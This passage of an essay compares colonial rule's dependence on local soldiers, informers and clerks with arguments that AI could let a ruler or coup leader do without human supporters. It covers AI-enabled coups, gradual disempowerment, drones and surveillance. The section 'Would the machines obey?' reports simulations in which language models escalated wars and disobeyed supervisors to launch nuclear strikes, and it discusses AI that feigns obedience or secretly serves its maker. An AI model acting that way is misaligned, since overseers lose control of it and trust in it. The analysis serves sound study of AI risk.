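Disarmament campaigns come closest to testing this explanation. If rifles were the main problem, districts that lost them should soon have needed fewer troops, even if the government had made no new allies there. Upper Burma and Iraq both became quieter after the British collected weapons. But in Burma the government was also fining villages and giving headmen new powers, and in Iraq it was about to install a king, so neither case shows how much disarmament contributed.

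## How far the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Colonial governments relied on local soldiers, informers, tax collectors and labourers because no weapon of the period could do their work. Several writers argue that AI could do this work, so that a ruler who controlled AI would need few or no supporters.

### From robot soldiers to a robot state

The idea that machines could free rulers from depending on people is older than modern AI. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needed secret police and informers. Slave owners, always outnumbered by their slaves, relied more on solidarity with one another than on better weapons. She allowed one possible exception, robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man at a push button destroy anyone he pleased.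 She repeated the passage in her book *On Violence*. The 1969 essay also quotes a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was wrong by at least half a century.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the idea to the whole state in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all refuse to help. AI systems that did these jobs and followed one person's orders would remove that limit. They call such systems loyal, meaning only that the systems obey that person, who could be a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Developers could also build systems that secretly served someone outside the chain of command, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves. They acknowledge that all of this would require AI much more advanced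 than any that existed in April 2025.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A dictator now needs a coalition to run the state, but might not need one if AI performed the state's main functions.

Another argument, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in January 2025, is that people could lose power without a coup. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a conference paper, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed humans to take part. If machines become better than people at nearly every job, governments and companies will be under pressure to use them and will have less reason to care what people want. In colonial terms, the governor would leave the emir in his palace rather than dismiss him, as a coup with AI would allow,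 but would have no reason to listen to him.

A coup is more like conquering a country than holding it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* to explain why a minority of an army can take over a country. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters seize the radio station, announce that they have won and hope nobody contradicts them. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of an automated army might be enough if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

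Keeping power afterwards is harder. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because opposition was so widespread. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. His argument therefore depends on AI doing all the jobs for which colonial governments needed local people, including fighting and running the country.

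### Soldiers

A Maxim gun needed a crew, and the crew could mutiny, as soldiers did in India in 1857 and at Khartoum in 1924. A weapon that needs no crew would remove this danger, which is one reason colonial history may understate what AI could do for a ruler.

Some weapons can already find and attack targets with little human help. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, such weapons have raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though human oversight varies. Many are drones, which can kill a man in a field but cannot search his house, take him prisoner or protect a headman at night. Britain had aircraft in Palestine but still needed infantry for those jobs.

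The historian Priya Satia compared air control with American drones in a 2014 essay. She saw in both the hope of policing distant places cheaply and discreetly from the air, and argued that people in the region would judge drones by their memories of British bombing. Drones can watch a village for days, which is an important advantage over the RAF's bombers. But in Pakistan the Americans still used informers on the ground, and for years they had the quiet consent of the Pakistani government. They sometimes attacked groups of men whose behaviour looked suspicious without knowing who the men were. The Americans also weren't trying to tax or govern the villages, so the drone campaign is weak evidence about holding a country.

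Robots that could do all of a soldier's work would change the cost of a garrison. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. A territory of 10 million people would need 200,000 soldiers and police at Malaya's ratio of 20 per thousand. Running that many robots day and night for a year would cost about $32 billion at $18 an hour and less than $2 billion at $1 an hour. Britain recruited Indians and Africans largely because British soldiers were too expensive and too few, and a government with cheap robots would not have that reason. But these prices are for robots that cannot match people at every task without significant technical progress.

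No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate one. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts instead have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention's members decide by consensus.

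The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Such a ban would rule out much of what a robot garrison might do in a war. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers armed conflict, not riots or ordinary policing, so even a binding protocol to it might not stop a government from using robots to keep order at home.

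### Informers

Colonial weapons could not help a district officer find out who was feeding the rebels. Facial recognition cameras and software that searches phone records can sometimes provide this kind of information, so AI could replace some informers as well as soldiers. This may set AI apart from the Maxim gun even more than its lack of a crew does.

Accuracy is a serious problem because rebels are usually a small part of the population. Suppose a district of a million people has 1,000 rebels, and a system correctly flags 99 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 990 rebels and 9,990 other people, so only one flagged person in eleven is a rebel. If an officer needs two days to check each case, checking the whole list will take about 100 officers a year. A system that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the others would produce a much shorter list, and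 about half the people on it would be rebels.

The Chinese government has used mass surveillance against the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples in Xinjiang, in western China. Documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 describe a police computer system that flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally detained another 706. A government that locks up two-thirds of the people its system flags can tolerate a very inaccurate system, but it still needs camps and guards to hold them.

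The authorities also advertised roughly 90,000 to 100,000 security posts in the year from August 2016, many times the usual number, according to the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold. Xinjiang had about 24 million people, so this was about four new posts per thousand inhabitants, nearly five times India's entire garrison ratio in 1889. Many of the posts were for assistant police at small street-corner stations, and many recruits came from the minorities under surveillance. More than a million officials also visited or stayed with local families. The government still relied on local intermediaries, even with some of the world's most intensive digital surveillance.

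Surveillance may have saved manpower despite these figures. The government was trying to watch and re-educate a whole population, which no colonial garrison attempted, and it might have needed even more people without computers. It also put the technology where it expected resistance, as had happened with aircraft in Iraq.

Studies of China as a whole allow better comparisons. The political scientist Xu Xu reported in 2021 that county governments spent more on public security and arrested more activists after adopting an earlier generation of digital surveillance. They also provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that officials who could identify their opponents had less need to win over everybody else. The extra money may have paid for equipment instead of officers, but surveillance did not make security cheaper. Xu's results therefore support the idea of gradual disempowerment better than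 the idea of a smaller garrison.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared protests with police purchases of facial recognition across China. The police bought more of it after local unrest. Places that already had more of it saw fewer protests under conditions, such as good weather, that normally bring people onto the streets. This is some of the best evidence that AI can discourage resistance before soldiers have to deal with it. But the main result concerns protests and doesn't show that these places had fewer police.

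Minxin Pei, another political scientist, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance still depends more on the Communist Party's organisation than on technology. He estimates that about 1 per cent of the population, or 10 people per thousand, serve as informants. That is a larger share than soldiers and armed police made up in any of the six colonial territories in quiet years, although most informants presumably do little.

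Most of this evidence is about older technology. Current language models can transcribe, translate and search huge numbers of conversations, which once took many trained listeners. A government could probably use them to employ fewer listeners, but it would still need officers to make arrests.

### Tax collectors and judges

Lugard's officers in Northern Nigeria would have needed almost a year to assess every household for tax. If an AI system could assess one household's records in a minute, a thousand copies could assess all 1.8 million households in 30 hours. Forethought expects that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of systems as capable as human experts, if those systems need no more computing than a human brain.

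Speed would not have helped Lugard much, because the village heads knew who owned which fields and herds but had few written records to give him. A modern government already has payrolls, land registers and bank accounts. If it can deduct a tax from an electronic account, it does not need to send a patrol to the house. People could avoid the deduction by going back to cash or barter, but many would find this difficult. Arabs in Palestine gave up their boycott of identity passes within weeks because they had to travel and sell their crops. AI could therefore replace tax collectors much more easily in a country with good digital records than in a poor rural one.

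Automation can also spread errors quickly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, checked welfare payments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight, which made people with irregular work appear to have been overpaid. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than advanced AI, and it ended partly because people could challenge it in court. A ruler who had got rid of independent courts might never hear about such mistakes or might not care about them.

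Someone also has to settle disputes over land, debt and marriage. A language model can compare documents and draft a judgment, but the loser still has to accept it or somebody has to enforce it. Emirs' judges and warrant chiefs settled such disputes in colonial Nigeria, yet people in the southeast attacked the warrant chiefs' courts. They might be just as hostile to an AI judge under a dictator's control.

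### Labourers

Colonies were worth holding partly because people there grew crops, dug mines and built railways. A governor who killed or drove away the workers lost the revenue from their work. If robots could farm and mine, a ruler would lose less by treating people badly. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because the government would have less need for the strikers' work.

Oil states are probably a better comparison for AI than colonies are. A government with large oil revenues can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing most of the population. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that since about 1980 autocracies with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies than those without. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, so the effect seems to depend on the institutions a country already has. Oil states still need human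 soldiers and police, so they test only part of the claim about AI.

Colonial history gives little reason to expect that a ruler who does not need people's labour will leave them alone, though some may. Where European settlers wanted land more than workers, they often drove the inhabitants off it.

### Engineers, chips and electricity

A ruler who replaced soldiers and clerks with AI would still need chips, power stations, data centres and robots, and people to build and repair them. In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013), Roger Berkowitz accepts that no tyrant is fully autonomous, since drones need people to build, program and maintain them. But he thinks an electrician or programmer can justify such work more easily than a policeman can justify arresting and killing dissenters. His view has some support from Palestine, where most Arab civil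 servants kept working during the revolt even though they sympathised with its aims.

A small number of engineers may be harder to replace than a large number of soldiers. When the Bengal Army mutinied, Britain could recruit tens of thousands of men in the Punjab within two years. Training people to run a chip factory would take much longer. Forethought expects this check on company leaders to weaken if AI takes over AI research, because leaders could then develop new systems without employees who might refuse or alert the public.

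Most governments would also depend on foreigners for the equipment. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and the machines that print their circuits come from one Dutch company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government or company can control them all. Foreign suppliers could then refuse to help a dictator, much as local rulers could refuse to help a colonial governor. But a refusal would take effect slowly, because the chips a government already had would keep working for years.

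Data centres and power lines need guards too, as the railway did in Iraq in 1920. A government that ran its robot army from a few large data centres would give its enemies targets as valuable as that railway, unless it could spread the computing out or put enough of it inside the robots.

### Would the machines obey?

A ruler who worried about mutinous soldiers would also have to worry about disobedient machines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played military or political leaders. In one study, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. These were simulations, and models might behave differently with real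 weapons, but the results give a dictator little reason to expect the obedience a one-man army would require.

AI systems are difficult to check in advance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could measure a Soviet missile's neutrons to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable test can detect harmful behaviour in AI before it happens. A ruler might therefore buy a robot army without being able to tell whether it secretly obeyed the company that made it. Forethought also considers a coup in which the AI only pretends to be obedient and later takes power from the person who used it.

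Copies of the same system may fail together, as regiments recruited from the same districts mutinied together in Bengal. Buying robots from several suppliers, like recruiting from several communities, would make a small mutiny more likely but a general one much less likely. Suppliers that use similar methods and data would probably share some flaws, though, so the protection would be incomplete.

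Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let nobody command enough of it to stage a coup. Sir Charles Wood wanted Indian regiments that would fire on one another, so that the government would be safe from its own soldiers. Forethought's proposal also divides armed force, but its purpose is to protect the country from the government.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because AI agents can move between computers and cannot be threatened with prison as human officials can. The essay concludes that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in any human sense. It also expects AI to leave many citizens unemployed and angry. But operators can control a machine without punishment, by retraining it or shutting it down, at least if it has not copied itself elsewhere. The unemployed would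 be a greater danger if AI replaced workers before it replaced soldiers. A ruler would then have to confront angry crowds with soldiers whose own relatives had lost their jobs.

### Ruling at home and ruling abroad

Colonial rulers were foreigners, but most of the arguments about AI concern people seizing power in their own country. This could make their task easier, since Lyall and Wilson blame nationalism for the poor record of foreign occupiers after 1918. A president who seized more power would speak the language and might have millions of supporters. He would also already have working tax offices, courts and police, whereas the British in Upper Burma had to build a new administration during a guerrilla war.

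But in an established democracy, a president would also face soldiers and citizens who expected the law to bind him. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, which makes a military coup in the United States very difficult today. Automation would weaken this protection only if the machines obeyed the president even when his orders were illegal.

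Colonial governments also answered to a public at home. Arendt thought Gandhi's non-violent resistance would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of England. She argued that England in India and France in Algeria had good reasons for restraint, because rule by violence abroad would eventually damage government at home. The British had a country to return to when holding a colony became too expensive. A dictator who loses power at home may lose his freedom or his life, so he has more reason to keep fighting.

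Robots could remove another restraint. The Algerian war divided France partly because families all over the country had sons in the army. A democracy that occupied a foreign territory with machines would lose few of its own people, so its voters might tolerate the occupation for longer. In this respect, AI could make foreign rule easier to sustain than it was for the European empires, even if the occupied people resisted just as strongly.

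### Replies to the AI arguments

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work has lost its value. But it finds little reason to think that everyone would lose power unless the AI systems were misaligned, that is, pursued goals their developers did not intend. If the systems did what their owners wanted, power would pass to a few officials, executives and investors. Supporters of the original argument reply that leaders might lose power even with obedient systems, because those who kept overruling their machines could lose out to rivals who did not. For most people the two outcomes might look much the same, since in both the government would no longer need their help.

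Another objection is that concentrated power may not last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why attempts to correct the situation would fail. The colonial cases support this caution, because British control of India looked secure in 1900 and ended within half a century. But it ended partly because Britain needed Indian soldiers, clerks and politicians. Forethought answers that a ruler with enough AI could replace even the allies who had helped him take power. If that became possible, people would lose one of the main ways they ended colonial rule.

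Courts, elections, rival companies and foreign governments might intervene before a ruler reached that point, but they would have to act while he still needed people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a war or other emergency could lead a government to install military AI with few safeguards. The description of *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Davidson, puts the estimated likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at 10 per cent over 30 years, or about 0.35 per cent a year if spread evenly. The figure is a personal judgement, since nobody has carried out such a coup.
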